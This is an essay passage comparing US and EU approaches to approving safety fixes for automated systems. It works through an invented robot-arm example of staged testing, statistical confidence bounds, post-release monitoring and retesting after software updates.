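American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule specifically governs the safety of automated driving. When a fault appears, the company chooses a remedy and NHTSA can review it later, as it is now doing with Waymo. The UN rules don't change this automatically. NHTSA asked the public in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) how the draft might relate to future American rules, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

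The advantage of review after release is speed. If an authority had needed two months to examine Waymo's fix, the faulty version would have stayed in use for two more months, unless the company had also kept its cars away from school buses. The drawback of the American approach is that nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the new software goes into public use.

A compromise would let a company release an urgent fix immediately but require it to file its test plan and results at the same time. The EU's yearly report comes too late for this.

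### A worked example: the arm and the hand

The following program is an illustration with invented numbers. A company sells a robot arm that fetches and sorts tools on a workbench. When told to hurry, the arm's old policy sometimes took the shortest path to a tool even if a person's hand was in the way. Engineers have retrained the policy.

The team first writes down the claim:

> With this version of the policy, the gripper moves to within 5 cm of a person's hand on fewer than 1% of exposures, at 95% confidence.

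An exposure occurs when someone asks the robot to hurry while a hand is within 30 cm of the direct path to the tool, and the arm then starts moving. If the arm freezes, the run doesn't count. The operating domain is an indoor workbench with 40 listed tools, one person, bare or gloved hands and spoken English. It excludes handing a tool to someone, because the gripper is supposed to approach a hand during that task.

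A limit of 1% would be far too lax if contact caused injuries. The company accepts it because a separate force limiter stops the arm at a light touch, and because it expects monitoring to lower the limit after release.

| Stage | Runs of the new policy | A clean result supports | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frames | 400, from 400 recordings | The policy no longer plans to approach the hand in these frames | One frame shows a genuine violation |
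| Paired simulation | 1,000 scenes, once each | A simulated rate below 0.3% | One run shows the behavior and the images are sound |
| Scene search | 10 searches of 1,000 runs | This search can't find the behavior, but no rate follows | One plausible scene brings the behavior back |
| Real arm, dummy hand | 299 trials | A real rate below 1% in the tested conditions | One trial shows the behavior |
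| Limited release | 1,000 exposures on 5 arms | A rate below 0.3% in use, if the logs miss nothing | One confirmed event |

The old policy plans to approach the hand in 120 of the 400 recorded frames, so the test can detect the behavior. The new policy never does. The team then replaces "hurry" with ten other phrases, such as "quick as you can". If any of them restores the old path, the new policy has learned to react to the word "hurry" rather than to hands. These checks take minutes and are meant to reject a bad version before anyone spends time on it, but they don't bound the rate of the behavior per run.

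**Paired simulation.** The team runs the old and new policies from the same 1,000 simulated scenes. The old policy shows the behavior in 150 and the new one in none. To check the simulator, the team rebuilds 20 real failures of the old policy that it had withheld from the engineers, and the simulator reproduces 17 of them. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, the new policy's real rate would be at most about 0.6%, which is lower than the claim requires. If the simulator reproduces only 30% of the new policy's failures, however, the limit rises to 1.2% and the claim fails. The team also compares how many tasks each policy completes.

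The scene search varies the hand's position, gloves and sleeves, the lighting, the tools and the wording of the request. As a control, the team also runs it on a version of the policy saved midway through retraining, which shows the behavior in 0.05% of random simulated runs. Nine out of ten searches find the behavior in that version, whereas 1,000 random runs would have about a 39% chance of finding it. Finding nothing in the new policy is therefore reasonably good evidence that no similar fault remains. The search would miss a fault that appears only when the hand holds a phone, because the team didn't include phones among the parameters.

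In each of the 299 real trials of the new policy, the team puts a dummy hand in a different place, sometimes on a motorized rail. The team mixes in 40 trials of the old policy in random order, so that a change in lighting or a slipped camera affects both policies. The old policy approaches the dummy in seven of them, close to its simulated rate of 15%. If it had ignored the dummy, the most likely explanation would be that the policy doesn't respond to the dummy as it would to a hand, and 299 trials without an approach would be weak evidence that the new policy avoids real hands. The EU's driving rules similarly require dummies to resemble real road users in the ways that matter to the sensors.

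Even a good policy can fail this stage. A policy with a true event rate of 0.2% has only about a 55% chance of getting through 299 trials without an event. If it fails, the team has to retrain it and start again with fresh scenes.

**Monitoring.** Five arms go to customers first. At 20 exposures per arm per working day, they collect 1,000 in two weeks. The team tests the logging by staging 20 violations with the dummy on these arms, and the logs record all 20. If the two weeks are clean, the violation rate in use is limited to about 0.44%, allowing for events the logs may have missed. The company then updates its other 200 arms. Each log entry includes the software version, the closest distance to the hand and a short video. Staff review a random sample of the runs that the software marked as clean.

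One event in, say, 50,000 exposures would be consistent with a claimed rate below 1%, but it would contradict an advertisement that the behavior is gone. The company's rule is to block hurried requests near hands on all arms until someone has examined the event.

The 1% claim rests on the 299 real trials. If a faulty policy has a one-in-20 chance of passing each of two tests, the team shouldn't multiply those chances to get a one-in-400 chance of passing both, because the tests may miss the same faults. For example, if the recordings, the simulation and the dummy all show only light-skinned hands, a policy that fails to notice darker hands could pass every stage.

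### When the software changes again

Suppose the company updates the arm every month. The team can run the recorded frames and simulated scenes overnight on each new version, and might plan 50 trials on the real arm per update. Those trials would almost certainly reveal a return to the old 15% rate, but they would detect a 1% rate only about 39% of the time. The 1% claim for a new version therefore needs either another 299 trials or a documented reason to count some of the earlier evidence.

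That reason is easy to get wrong, because the update may change something other than the policy, as in Waymo's August 2025 release. A new speech recognizer could start transcribing an impatient "come on" that the old one dropped, and the policy would then receive requests it had never met in testing. A useful rule is to repeat the full real trials whenever an update alters what the policy sees or hears, how the motors carry out its actions, or the policy itself. EU approval has a somewhat similar rule for hardware, under which the manufacturer must notify the authority of sensor changes, and these then need further assessment.

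An amendment by the European Commission (2026) also requires car manufacturers to extend safety-management duties to any organization involved in developing, building or deploying the system. An equivalent rule for the arm would cover the supplier of the speech recognizer.

### Can a small developer afford it?

A common objection to such programs is that only large companies can pay for them. For the arm, building a simulator that resembles the workbench and collecting enough real failures to check it would probably cost more than running the tests. The 339 real trials take about 23 hours, or three working days, at four minutes each. The simulated runs, including the searches on three versions of the policy, take about a week on one computer if each lasts 20 seconds.

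A small company could leave the simulator out and still make the 1% claim, which depends on the real trials. It would lose the simulator search, its best chance of finding an odd scene before a customer does. A much stronger claim, that the rate is below 0.1%, would take 2,995 trials, or about five working weeks. A company that retrains every month would replace each model before finishing its trials.

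The company can also narrow the claim. If the arm always slows down when it detects a hand, the company needs less evidence about what the policy does at full speed, but it also needs evidence that the arm detects hands, including gloved and partly hidden ones.

The person at the workbench faces the same risk whoever made the arm, so it is better for small companies to share the cost of testing than to provide weaker evidence. Several developers could use the same dummy hands, scene descriptions and test laboratory. The EU rules already let a manufacturer carry over results from earlier assessments of its simulator. Shared scenes would soon end up in the developers' training data, so the laboratory would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.
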